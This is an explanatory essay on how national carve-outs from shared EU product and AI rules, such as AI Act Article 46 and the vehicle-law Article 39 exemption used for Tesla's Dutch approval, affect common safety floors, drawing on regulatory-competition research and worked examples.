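# National carve-outs from shared AI rules and their effect on safety floors

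## What national carve-outs are and how the EU sets a common safety floor

The European Union (EU) sets common safety rules for many goods sold in its 27 member states, including toys, machinery and medical devices. Since 2024 it has also had common rules for artificial intelligence (AI), in a regulation called the AI Act. Many of these laws contain a national carve-out, which is a clause that lets a member state depart from the common rule. Carve-outs can let a state be stricter or laxer than its neighbours, and they differ a good deal in how far their effects reach beyond the state that uses them.

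Suppose an EU government wants its electricity grid operator to start using a new control system before winter. The system runs on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems developers build on them. The developer has not finished the checks that the common rules require, but the government wants to allow the system onto its own market anyway. Before making their own decisions, the other 26 governments could watch how the system behaves in a working grid and learn what a regulator should have asked. But if developers take their newest systems to whichever country admits them first, a government that insists on complete checks loses investment to its neighbours and may weaken those checks to compete. Which effect is stronger, and under what conditions, is an old question in European product law, and several decades of experience with cars, chemicals and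 banks bear on it.

A derogation is a carve-out that lets a state depart from a common duty under set conditions. Article 46 of the AI Act, reproduced on the website RGPD under the heading *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, is an example. It lets a national market surveillance authority (the office that polices products on the market) admit a specific AI system to its own territory before the conformity checks are finished, if there are exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of key infrastructure. A clause that lets states demand more than an EU minimum is also a carve-out, but it is not a derogation because it releases nobody from a duty.

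### From requirement to sale in every state

For most products the common system works in three steps, based on the template in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). First, an EU law sets the requirements, usually in broad terms without technical detail. Second, the product is checked against them. Makers check low-risk goods themselves, but for riskier ones the law requires a private assessor, called a "notified body" because a member state must notify it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, as competent. Third, once the product has passed, it may go on sale in every member state. Most products then carry the CE marking, by which the maker declares that the product meets all the rules and takes full responsibility for it. Cars have a separate system, in which a national authority gives the approval.

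The safety floor is the lowest level of protection that the common rules and their enforcement secure in every state. A product that passes its checks in one state can be sold in all 27, so the floor is only as high as the checks of the least careful national authority. The exception is when authorities in other states catch unsafe products later, in shops or warehouses.

The AI Act follows this design for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk, though the checks are lighter than that label suggests. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, sets out which check applies to which system. Where AI is a safety part of a product that already needs an outside assessor, as many medical devices do, the AI goes through the same procedure as the product. For stand-alone systems in areas such as education,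 employment and law enforcement, the developer checks its own system and no notified body takes part. The exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, but a developer that fully applies the official technical standards may choose to check those itself too. Critical infrastructure is on the stand-alone list, so the check that the government in the example wants to skip would probably be one that the developer performs on its own product. The underlying AI model has a different supervisor, the Commission's AI Office.

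The risk class of AI inside a product comes from the law on that product. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the class therefore takes too little account of the risks that AI itself brings.

### How the system grew, 1979 to 2008

In the 1970s, a product could be legal to sell in France but not in Germany. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, could replace differing national rules with one common rule, a process called harmonisation, but this was slow and required every government's consent. A dispute over a blackcurrant liqueur led to another approach.

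In September 1976 Rewe, a cooperative in Cologne, asked to import Cassis de Dijon, which contains 15 to 20% alcohol. German rules required at least 25% for fruit liqueurs, and the federal spirits monopoly told Rewe that it could not sell the drink. The Court of Justice of the European Communities decided the case in *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979). The judges saw no valid reason to bar a drink lawfully made and sold in one member state from the others. Lawyers call this principle mutual recognition. Where no common rule exists, however, a state may keep a rule that obstructs trade if the rule is necessary for what the judges called "mandatory requirements", which include public health and consumer protection.

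Germany's lawyers had told the Court that if French law decided what German shops could sell, the least demanding state would set the standard for everybody, and a single state could in effect legislate for the whole Community without the others even knowing. This resembles a race to the bottom, in which states loosen rules or checks one after another to attract firms, so that all end below the level they would choose together. The problem Germany described requires only a rule that one state's permission counts everywhere, even if states are not competing for firms.

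The judges did not address that prediction directly. On health, they pointed out that Germans could already buy many weak drinks and mostly diluted the strong ones. On consumer protection, they held that a label showing the origin and alcohol content was enough. Labelling works well for liqueur, since the buyer can read the alcohol content and bears most of the consequences, but much less well for a pressure cooker, a pesticide or a grid control system, where the danger is hard to see or falls on someone else. A state could still invoke the mandatory requirements to keep imports of these more dangerous products out, and only a common rule would open the market.

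The Council (1985), in which ministers of the member states vote on European laws, therefore approved a quicker way to write common rules, called the New Approach. Legislators would set only the essential safety requirements for whole families of products, instead of drafting a technical law for each product. European standards bodies would write voluntary technical specifications, and authorities would have to presume that a product built to them was safe enough to sell. A manufacturer could use a different design if it proved by other means that the design met the essential requirements.

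The resolution also said that harmonisation must not lower "existing and justified levels of protection in the Member States". It required each law to include a safeguard clause, under which a state that found a product dangerous could take it off the market, even if its paperwork was in order, and had to report this to the Commission. If the Commission found the step justified, every other state had to block the product too. One state's stricter judgement could therefore spread to the rest, the reverse of what Germany feared in 1979.

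The Council chose "total harmonization", now more commonly called full harmonisation, as the general rule. Under full harmonisation, one European rule replaces the national ones and acts as both a floor and a ceiling, so a state needs a carve-out to set a stricter or looser rule. Minimum harmonisation sets only a floor, so states may go stricter without a carve-out.

The *Single European Act* (1986), published in the Official Journal of the European Communities, ended the national veto over most laws for the internal market. These laws could now pass by a qualified majority, a weighted vote of the governments. The treaty took effect in July 1987, according to the think tank Civitas in *Single European Act*. In a written answer to Parliament, recorded in Hansard as *HC Deb 09 December 1985 vol 88 c419W* (1985), Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, had given examples of measures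 that would no longer need unanimity. Common technical standards came first on her list, because objections from one or two states frequently held them up.

Majority voting meant that other states could outvote those with strict rules and lower their protection. The drafters added two safeguards. First, the Commission had to start from a high level of protection whenever it proposed a law on health, safety, the environment or consumers. Second, a state that still thought its own rules necessary after a majority vote could notify the Commission of them and keep applying them once the Commission had confirmed them. Both majority voting and the opt-out remain in Article 114 of today's EU treaty, on which the AI Act is based.

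The treaty also provided for minimum harmonisation on workplace safety and the environment, which left states free to set stricter rules indefinitely. It allowed derogations for economies that would struggle to adapt to the internal market, but these had to be temporary and disturb the common market as little as possible.

By 2008 a large body of product law followed the New Approach, and its weaknesses were known. The European Parliament and Council drew up the template described above partly to fix them. They acknowledged in the preamble that the old criteria had not produced a uniformly high standard of work among notified bodies. They also decided against general exemptions for small firms, which often ask for them. They reasoned that exemptions might suggest that small firms' products were second-rate, and would leave national authorities with a complicated set of rules to supervise.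 They preferred to keep the requirements the same for everyone and adjust the checking procedure to the size of the firm. The AI Act built on this framework sixteen years later.

### The rule on paper and the checks in practice

A common safety floor has two parts, the written rule and its enforcement, and either can weaken while the other stays the same.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Until then, these duties do not bind the developers of such systems. The amendments also tightened the Act in some ways, by banning more kinds of AI and giving the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to the law firm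 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

For ordinary goods, enforcement has been weaker than the rules themselves. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that customs officers checked 203 of every million imports for compliance with product rules in 2022, but only 82 of every million in 2024. Legislators had not relaxed the rules, but checks did not keep pace with the number of parcels: consignments worth up to €150 rose from 1.4 billion to 4.6 billion over the same two years. Inspectors working inside the market checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. The Commission still judged this "insufficient" and found the performance of national authorities uneven.

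In spring 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests found 84% dangerous. The inspectors had deliberately picked goods with a high risk of non-compliance, so these figures don't represent products in general. Official alerts about dangerous products reached 4,671 in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure. That increase is harder to interpret, because alerts rise both when more dangerous products arrive and when inspectors get better at finding them.

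In October 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's testing companies, called for an EU product safety agency, arguing that the single market needs equal enforcement as well as uniform rules. Its members earn money from product checks, so they have an interest in more of them. But Ashton reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, had similarly concluded in April that the rules are sound and the problem is enforcement.

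Carve-outs are harder to judge because a state can lower the safety floor without one, by checking products less than its neighbours do. A state that uses a carve-out but supervises the product closely may not lower the floor.

### Five questions that sort carve-outs

A national carve-out can be stricter or looser than the common rule. The workplace clause of the Single European Act allows stricter ones, letting a state keep or add tougher protection for its workers. Stricter carve-outs can obstruct trade, but they do not lower anybody's protection. The worry about a falling safety floor concerns looser carve-outs, such as Article 46 of the AI Act.

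A looser permission does far more damage if it is valid in every state than if it is valid in only one. An authorisation under Article 46 applies only in the state that grants it, so other states can keep the system out and are affected mainly through competition for firms. If the clause worked like the mutual recognition applied to Cassis de Dijon, they would have to accept the system itself.

It also matters who decides whether to grant an exception. A government that grants its own has a conflict of interest, particularly if the firm that benefits is a large local employer. Under the 1986 opt-out, the state had to notify the Commission of its rules, and the Commission had to confirm them.

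How long a carve-out lasts depends partly on what ends it. Some permissions run to a fixed date. The one in Article 46 lasts for a limited period while the developer completes the checks, which must be done "without undue delay". This suits an emergency, but the period's length depends on how fast the checks go, and a developer whose product is already on the market has less reason to hurry.

Finally, carve-outs differ in the proof of safety that the state or the firm must give. EU vehicle law has an equivalence test, under which a maker whose new technology does not fit the existing rules must show that it is at least as safe as technology that does. The 1986 opt-out required no comparable proof. The Commission had to verify that the national rules were not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised barrier to trade, which tests the state's motives. That made sense for a state that wanted more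 protection than the others. For a state that wants less, checking motives does not establish whether products are safe, since a government can act in good faith and still allow a dangerous one.

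## How competition between regulators can lower or raise standards

Whether a looser carve-out lowers the safety floor depends a good deal on how other countries respond. They may loosen their own rules to keep firms from leaving, keep stricter rules and lead foreign producers to meet them, or wait and learn from the country that went first. Much of the writing on these responses comes from the United States, whose states have long competed for firms within one market.

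### The race to the bottom

*Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) gives a classic description of a race to the bottom. The US Supreme Court had struck down a Florida tax on chain stores, and Brandeis thought that states should be free to restrict large corporations. To explain how corporations had grown so large, he traced the history of company law. States had long capped the capital that a company could raise and limited its lines of business and its debts. Then New Jersey began to offer looser charters, including a general power to hold shares in other companies, and firms went there to incorporate.

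New York dropped its $5 million cap on company capital in 1890, after companies had started to leave. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated in New Jersey. New York loosened its general law again later that year, but New Jersey still attracted 1,336 new companies in the first seven months of 1899, with more than $2 billion of authorised capital. New York revised its law once more in 1901. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," Brandeis wrote. In his account, the large states gave up their limits because they thought them futile when a company could get its charter in another state, and because they did not want to lose the revenue as well, not because they had come to believe the limits were wrong.

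Brandeis was arguing for one side of a lawsuit, and not every state joined the race to loosen corporate law. Texas, for example, still capped the capital of certain companies in 1933. But firms could escape a state's limits by moving only their paperwork, since a company with a New Jersey charter could do all its business in New York.

Rules on products are harder to escape by relocating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that works with environmental regulators, made this point about the car industry in a 2017 briefing. A standard for cars sold in a country raises costs equally for every maker, wherever it builds them, so a maker gains nothing by moving its factory abroad. But if an approval from any one authority is valid in every state, a maker subject to the same standard can still choose who checks its cars. It can apply to the authority it expects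 to be fastest or most lenient, a practice called regulatory shopping. Companies did something similar in the late 1800s when they incorporated in New Jersey for its lenient corporate law while operating in other states.

Competing states sometimes stop loosening their rules. Most large American companies are chartered in Delaware, and Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. Magnuson, in *The Race to the Middle*, expects states to converge on mainstream rules, partly because corporations prefer familiar rules and partly because such rules are less likely to provoke federal intervention. In the EU, the Commission and the legislators could apply similar pressure by tightening or withdrawing a carve-out, though their power to do so differs from one law to another.

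### The race to the top

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can also push standards up. He called this the "California effect", after the state that has led the US on car emission standards since the early 1970s. Vogel and Kagan restate the argument in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, where they say that under certain circumstances economic integration strengthens consumer and environmental protection, contrary to what many environmentalists feared.

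California is too large a market for most carmakers to give up. A carmaker that has to build a cleaner car for California may find it cheaper to sell that model everywhere than to make two. Once it has paid for the cleaner design, it also gains if other states adopt the same standard, because rivals that don't have such a design must then pay to develop one. These firms therefore lobby for stricter rules.

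California can raise standards elsewhere only if it can turn away cars that don't meet its own standard. When one EU state grants a permission, the others keep that power in full only if the permission is valid in that state alone. The firm then has to satisfy the stricter states to reach their customers. For example, until the EU decides on the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system, the approval is valid in another member state only if that state accepts it.

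### States as laboratories

Supporters of national experiments usually quote Brandeis too, from a dissent he wrote a year before the one on chain stores. The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required anyone making ice for sale to get a licence, which the state could refuse if existing plants already met the need. Brandeis argued in *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories* that the law should stand because a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

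Both dissents defended a state that wanted to restrict business more than its neighbours did. Ice was also a fairly local trade, so if the law had failed, most of the harm would have fallen on the people of Oklahoma. Lawyers have since applied the idea much more broadly. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note its use in the Supreme Court to defend state control over matters from medical marijuana to jury procedure. When a state permits the sale of a risky product, somebody has to check that it can do so "without risk to the rest of the country".

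A European version of the idea puts more weight on comparing results. In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) describe much of EU rule-making as "experimentalist governance". The member states and EU institutions agree on broad goals, such as good water quality or a unified energy grid, and on ways to measure progress. National ministries and regulators then pursue the goals in their own way. In return, they report their results and have them compared with those of others, and everyone revises the goals and measures based on what they learn. In *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011), Sabel and Zeitlin stress that even the goals are provisional. Under this scheme, states are free to differ so that they can learn from one another. A carve-out that requires neither common measurements nor reports gives states that freedom but teaches the others little.

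### Why states may experiment too little

A state that runs a trial pays for it, and its residents bear any harm it does, while other states can study the results for free. Each state therefore has a reason to let another go first. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2015), Callander and Harstad trace this objection to Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), which applied it to politicians seeking office. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, instead interprets the 1980 model as one in which politicians earn rewards for doing better than their neighbours but do not adjust their choices to what the neighbours do.

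States copy each other's laws. Strumpf reports that ten states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

A simplified version of Callander and Harstad's model shows how copying can discourage trials. Two identical states can each try a new policy. A trial costs 0.3 and succeeds half the time, and a successful policy is worth 1 to each state that adopts it. A state on its own would run a trial, because the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. If its neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps only if the neighbour's fails and the state's own succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. The state's expected gain is then 0.25, which is less than the cost, so it waits. But the neighbour would also gain 0.25 from the second trial, so the two states together would gain 0.5 for a cost of 0.3.

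In the full model, the two states have different preferences and choose which policy to try. Both would do best if each tried something the other could use. Instead, each picks a policy that suits its neighbour less, even if that policy is somewhat worse for itself, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial instead of copying. This distortion is stronger when the states are more alike. If governments behave this way with carve-outs, the number of national trials does not reliably show how much other states can learn from them.

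Callander and Harstad's remedy is for a central government to impose one policy on all states later. Each state wants its own policy to be chosen, so it has a reason to run a trial and to pick a policy that other states could accept, which creates a kind of tournament. Callander told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that such guidance is "exactly what's needed" for states to work as laboratories. The drawback is that the losing state may end up with a policy that suits it badly. The EU's provisional approvals for new vehicle technologies work similarly, since the national approval comes first and the EU decision later. The effect on safety depends largely on how the central government picks the winner. If it adopts whichever policy is already in use in the most states, it rewards states for acting quickly.

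Strumpf compared separate regional decisions with one central decision that applies everywhere. The central government experiments more when there are many regions and when results in one region are a good guide to results in another, because regions then gain the most by waiting for others to experiment. Regions may experiment more when they have several new policies to choose from, since each learns more by testing something different. *Laboratories of Democracy*, which models politicians who care about their careers, finds instead that local control produces more learning only if the districts are sufficiently alike. Both results come from mathematical models, and both can hold because similarity gives a state more reason to wait but makes each trial more useful to the others. Strumpf notes that earlier empirical studies had documented regions copying each other's policies without examining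 whether this changed the rate of innovation.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm wants approval for a new product, and approval from one state is valid in the whole Union. The product brings a gain of 10 in jobs and taxes to the state that hosts the firm, and a gain of 20 to users. The expected harm is 60. Use and harm are spread across states in proportion to population. A host state with 5% of the population gets the whole hosting gain of 10, a user benefit of 1 and a harm of 3. It has a net gain of 8, so it approves the product, although the Union as a whole loses 30.

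This can happen in large states too. A state with a share *s* of the population gains 10 − 40*s*, which is positive for any share below 25%. Germany, the largest member state, has less than a fifth of the EU's population, so all 27 governments would approve. A state with 5% of the population would accept an expected harm of up to 220, although the Union as a whole loses once the harm exceeds 30.

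A state that refuses to approve a product does not protect its residents if another state will approve it anyway. The residents suffer the same harm, and their government loses the chance to host the firm. Even a state with 30% of the population, which would refuse if the decision were its alone, does better to approve once it expects another state to do so. New York was in much the same position in the 1890s.

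If the approval is valid only at home and the hosting gain shrinks in proportion to the smaller market, to 0.5, the state's result is 0.5 + 1 − 3 = −1.5, and it refuses. Every term now scales with the state's population, so the state loses exactly when the Union would lose from approving the product everywhere. The state therefore makes the right decision by following its own interest, without supervision.

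That assumes the harm stays within the state and the gain from hosting shrinks with the market. The table shows what happens to a state with 5% of the population when either assumption fails.

| Approval | Hosting gain | Users' gain in the state | Harm to the state | State's result | Union's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid everywhere | 10 | 1 | 3 | +8 | −30 |
| Valid at home, gain shrinks | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
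| Valid at home, harm spreads across the Union | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | +1.35 | −1.5 |
| Valid at home, full gain, new to the Union | 10 | 1 | 3 | +8 | +8 |
| Valid at home, full gain, taken from another state | 10 | 1 | 3 | +8 | −2 |

A permission that applies only at home no longer protects neighbouring countries if the harm crosses borders. The state approves a system once more than half of the harm falls outside its borders. This could happen with a control system for an electricity grid, because a failure in one country's grid can spread to connected grids.

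The hosting gain may also not shrink. A firm might move its research staff to the first state that admits its product, because it wants a working installation to show to customers elsewhere. That state then approves the product if it keeps a gain of more than 2 out of the original 10. If the jobs are new to the Union, no other state loses jobs, and the approving state has accepted a risk to its own residents in exchange for them. If the jobs come from another state, that state has a reason to loosen its rules too.

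Even then, the race may stop early. Suppose the Union has twenty equal states and the firm picks at random among those that approve. Each state that approves loses 2, which is the harm minus the benefit to its users. If only one state approves, it can expect a hosting gain of 10, but if four approve, each can expect 2.5. A fifth could expect only 2, which just covers its loss, so it has no reason to join. The four approving states together lose 8, most of the 10 they were competing for.

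The same calculation also illustrates the free-riding problem. Suppose the lessons from a trial are worth 20 to the Union, again spread by population. The state's share is 1, which raises its result from −1.5 to −0.5, so it still refuses, although the Union would gain 18.5. Limiting an approval to home territory removes the incentive to approve too much, but the state still has too little reason to try products from which others would learn.

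The example also assumes that the approving state suffers no special penalty if the product goes wrong, and that everyone knows the expected harm. If other states could stop accepting its approvals or make it pay compensation, it might lose more than the 8 it gained. The expected harm of a new technology is rarely known, and a government that honestly estimates it at 25 instead of 60 will approve the product under either rule.

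### What tests of the race to the bottom have found

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) argues that a race between regulators requires firms that are willing to move and governments that set their rules with that in mind. Its survey of research on labour rules, environmental protection, company law and finance found that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances". Much more often, political pressures inside each state produced lasting differences between states. This resembles the pattern that the economist Charles Tiebout described in 1956, in which people settle where the local mix of taxes and services suits them. When rules did converge, the reason was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than a race.

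The ten essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* likewise report a mixture of continued differences and movement towards stricter standards.

The evidence for a race to the top is also uneven. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, tested whether California's lead on car emissions extended to environmental policy in general. They tracked pollution control costs in each US state from 1977 to 1994, modelled each state as comparing its costs with those of other states, and found that California had "at best a minor role".

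*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* examined one industry rather than total pollution spending, and trade between particular countries. Developing countries that exported cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards at home. The study describes this association as consistent with an upward pull through trade. The different results make sense if the pull works through the product itself. An imported car has to meet the importing country's emission standards, but the factory that made it does not have to meet that country's pollution rules, and a measure of total abatement costs includes a great deal of spending on factory pollution.

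Neither of these two studies settles what would happen below a common minimum. Fredriksson and Millimet compared American states between 1977 and 1994, when federal environmental minimums already applied. Swire, who takes the fear of a race to the bottom more seriously than many economists do, argues that competition between the states would probably go badly wrong if the federal government repealed those minimums. A derogation removes part of the common minimum in one state, so the fact that races are rare above a minimum is only modestly reassuring.

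Carve-outs may also be among the rare cases that meet Carruthers and Lamoreaux's first condition, that firms move in response to differences in regulation. Moving a factory is expensive, which probably explains much of the absence of a race to the bottom in environmental law. Applying for a permit in another country costs far less, and a permit valid across the Union, like Malta's licences for crypto firms, lets a firm serve every member state from there. It is harder to see whether governments compete for such applicants, because studies of written standards or pollution spending would miss an authority that kept its rules unchanged but read applications less carefully.

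### Four signs for judging a carve-out

Four signs help to establish which of these accounts fits a particular carve-out.

Applicants may cluster in one state. Carmakers, for example, reasonably go to authorities that know cars, so a state's share of approvals means little unless compared with its share of the industry. Clustering is more suspicious when the firms have no other connection to the state, or apply there after an authority elsewhere has rejected them.

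When a state competes with other regulators for applications, its checks may become less thorough. Useful measures of thoroughness include staff per application, refusal rates and the amount of testing the authority does itself. Speed alone is ambiguous, because an experienced authority can be fast and thorough. The best evidence of weak checks comes when somebody else re-examines the same products and finds defects that the first authority missed.

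Other states may loosen their own rules in response to a carve-out. This is a race to the bottom only if they do so because they fear losing firms. Governments that relax a rule at the same time because they face the same shortage are not competing. Other states may instead refuse the product or tighten their own checks, which would support Vogel's account of how standards rise.

A national carve-out may eventually lower or raise the common rule or its enforcement. This effect matters most, and it can take years to appear. For example, a carve-out can attract applicants, weaken one authority's checks and cause a scandal that leads legislators to adopt stricter rules for everyone. The safety floor then ends up higher, but the assessment should also count the losses of people exposed to unsafe products in the meantime.

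## Provisional national approval followed by an EU vote: new vehicle technologies

EU vehicle law contains a carve-out that works much like the remedy Callander and Harstad proposed for states that experiment too little. A carmaker whose technology breaks an EU rule can ask a single national authority for an exemption. That authority may allow the technology on its country's roads immediately, and the member states then vote on whether to allow it across the EU. Tesla used this process for a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes in towns as well as on motorways. The Dutch authority approved the system in April 2026, and the member states may vote on it on 15 December.

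### How the exemption works

Before a car can be sold in the European Union, its design normally needs a type-approval, an authority's certificate that it meets the rules. A type-approval from one member state is valid in all of them. Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) makes an exception for "new technologies or new concepts" that conflict with the rules.

The manufacturer applies to a national approval authority. It must explain why its technology is incompatible with particular rules, describe the consequences for safety and the environment, and set out how it will provide at least as much protection as those rules do. It must also submit test results that prove this. This equivalence requirement compares the technology only with the rules it would be exempt from, and these may protect people less than a good modern car already does. If the proof is complete, the authority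 must grant the approval, subject to the Commission's authorisation.

While the Commission decides, the authority may issue a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. The certificate must show this limit in its heading. The authority must also promptly send the Commission and the other member states a file with the maker's reasons, safety measures and test results.

Any other state may then accept the provisional approval for its own territory. It only has to notify the first authority in writing. Article 39 does not require it to test the vehicle or publish its reasons.

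The Commission puts its decision to a vote of national government officials in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Germany and France together have about a third of that population, so they could block an approval with only a couple of medium-sized allies. The Commission can attach restrictions, such as a cap on the number of vehicles, and an approval it authorises lasts at least 36 months.

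If the Commission formally refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later, though cars built under it before then may still go on sale in the states that accepted it. Article 39 sets no deadline for the decision, so the provisional approval stays in force while the committee keeps postponing its vote. Delay therefore hurts a maker much less once several states have accepted its product.

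If the EU vote approves the exemption, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the common rule immediately. Governments write many vehicle rules at the United Nations, and if the common rule is one of these, the Commission must propose the amendment there. Once the amended rule covers the technology, any restrictions on the exemption end.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for road safety, objects to this link between the exemption and the common rule. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter to the Commission, ETSC argued that the two articles together turn a vote on one company's product into a major policy decision on assisted driving, which officials take behind closed doors. In *ADAS L2 developments* (2026), a slide presentation, Gouweleeuw and Mostert, two officials of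 the Dutch vehicle authority (RDW), described Article 40 more favourably, saying that it would start a public discussion of the rules with all stakeholders. It does, but only when the product is already legal in every member state, and by then it is awkward to conclude that the rule should stay as it was.

### Earlier exemptions

The route predates the 2018 regulation. Under *Directive 2007/46/EC* (2007), an EU state could provisionally approve a non-conforming technology for its own territory while it waited for the Commission's decision, and any restriction on the approval lapsed once the rules were updated to cover the technology. It is hard to establish how many makers have used the route under either law, partly because the committee meets in private and its papers have sometimes omitted the maker's name.

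In a December 2017 case, Germany sought permission to certify a system that changes lanes automatically. The committee postponed its November vote because of concerns about the minimum distance between vehicles. A Commission official then reported that bilateral meetings had produced an agreement, and 24 states voted in favour, with one abstention. ETSC's *‘Safety concerns’ over mystery exemption to EU safety rules* (2018) pointed out that the minutes did not explain the agreement or show how each state had voted. The Commission did not name the manufacturer, but ETSC guessed that it was Mercedes-Benz, which had a lane-change assistant that worked at up to 180 km/h.

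Some exemptions for steering equipment around that time stayed close to rules that governments were already writing. ETSC (2018) welcomed the Commission's statement in its decisions that the systems met a draft update of the UN steering rule. The draft gave the authorities something definite to test against.

In March 2024 the committee voted on systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. This time governments had not agreed on a draft, and days earlier a UN task force had failed to settle whether to regulate hands-free driving. According to ETSC (2024), supporters of the exemptions mainly argued that a hands-free system that watches the driver's eyes would be no less safe than what the older steering rule, UN Regulation 79, allowed. That rule let drivers take their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds and did not require the car to check where they were looking. ETSC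 replied that the Dutch Safety Board had already found that rule inadequate, and that a fairer comparison would be a system that watches the driver's eyes and also requires hands on the wheel. ETSC's comparison better tests whether hands-off driving adds risk, but Article 39 refers to the protection that existing rules provide, and on that reading the comparison with Regulation 79 was legitimate.

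ETSC's *EU approves ‘hands off’ level 2 driving systems despite safety fears* (2024) reported that the committee had approved both Ford's BlueCruise and BMW's system. By the end of July drivers could use BlueCruise in 15 European countries (Ford, 2024). BMW had started with a limited German exemption for its 5 Series in 2023. The company now says it no longer needs exemptions, because its systems are approved under the newer UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance. In 2026 another EU act brought systems under that regulation into ordinary whole-vehicle approval. ETSC opposed hands-off driving but had called the new regulation an upgrade on the old one.

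The exemptions were followed by a common rule, as Article 40 intends, and none of these documented cases ended in a refusal. It is less clear how the systems performed on the road afterwards. On 31 March 2026, in a finding centred on BlueCruise, the US National Transportation Safety Board linked two fatal American crashes to drivers' overreliance on assisted driving. Europe has no equivalent body to investigate how the system performs there, as ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* complained.

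### The Dutch approval

Tesla sold its system as FSD (Full Self-Driving) Supervised and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. Legally, the car does not drive itself and the driver remains responsible, so national laws on driverless vehicles are not relevant. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over, and sensors check whether they do. According to the RDW, the car warns an inattentive driver and eventually disables the system for a while if the warnings do not help.

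Tesla's system conflicts with UN Regulation 171 partly because it is end-to-end, meaning that one large machine-learning model turns sensor data directly into commands to the car. A conventional system uses separate components to sense the surroundings, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out, so engineers can write a limit into the plan. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, end-to-end systems may not meet the regulation's requirements because engineers cannot always bind them to fixed numerical limits, and because traditional tests work poorly when results are harder to repeat.

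The RDW's procedure therefore combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a check of its simulation tools, track tests, a sort of driving exam on public roads, and monitoring after approval. The officials stressed that the authority, its technical testers and the manufacturer must work closely together from as early as possible. Close contact helps an authority understand an unfamiliar system, but it also gives the authority a stake in a project it will have to judge.

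Tesla tried to speed up the approval by announcing that it would come in February 2026 and calling on people to thank the RDW, before the RDW had decided whether it could approve the system at all, according to heise online's *Tesla FSD in the EU*. The RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April, after more than 18 months of work. It had carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe by cars with the system with data from the newest Teslas without it. The RDW's own data experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis.

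In April the RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver strictly. In June it called the system only "at least as safe". Article 39 requires no more than that, but the RDW did not explain why it changed the wording.

### What 24 million kilometres can prove

The RDW's June statement, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, followed questions in the Dutch parliament. The RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had by then driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", an average of 600 km per car over roughly ten weeks. It did not say what makes an incident relevant, or whether the total includes driving with the system switched off.

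The statement implies at least that nobody died. Deaths are rare and mostly independent of one another, so if the true rate is *r* deaths per kilometre, the chance of seeing none over *N* kilometres is about e^(−*rN*). The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/*N*, which for 24 million kilometres is 125 deaths per billion kilometres.

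About 700 people a year die on Dutch roads, where motor vehicles cover about 150 billion kilometres, or roughly 5 deaths per billion kilometres. The clean record therefore rules out only systems more than about 25 times as deadly as average Dutch traffic.

| True deaths per billion km | Compared with Dutch traffic | Deaths expected over 24 million km | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the same | 0.12 | 89% |
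| 10 | twice as high | 0.24 | 79% |
| 50 | 10 times as high | 1.2 | 30% |
| 125 | 25 times as high | 3 | 5% |

None of this is evidence that the system is dangerous. A safe system would most likely have produced the same record. Even a single death would have been weak evidence of danger, because at the ordinary Dutch rate there was an 11% chance of at least one.

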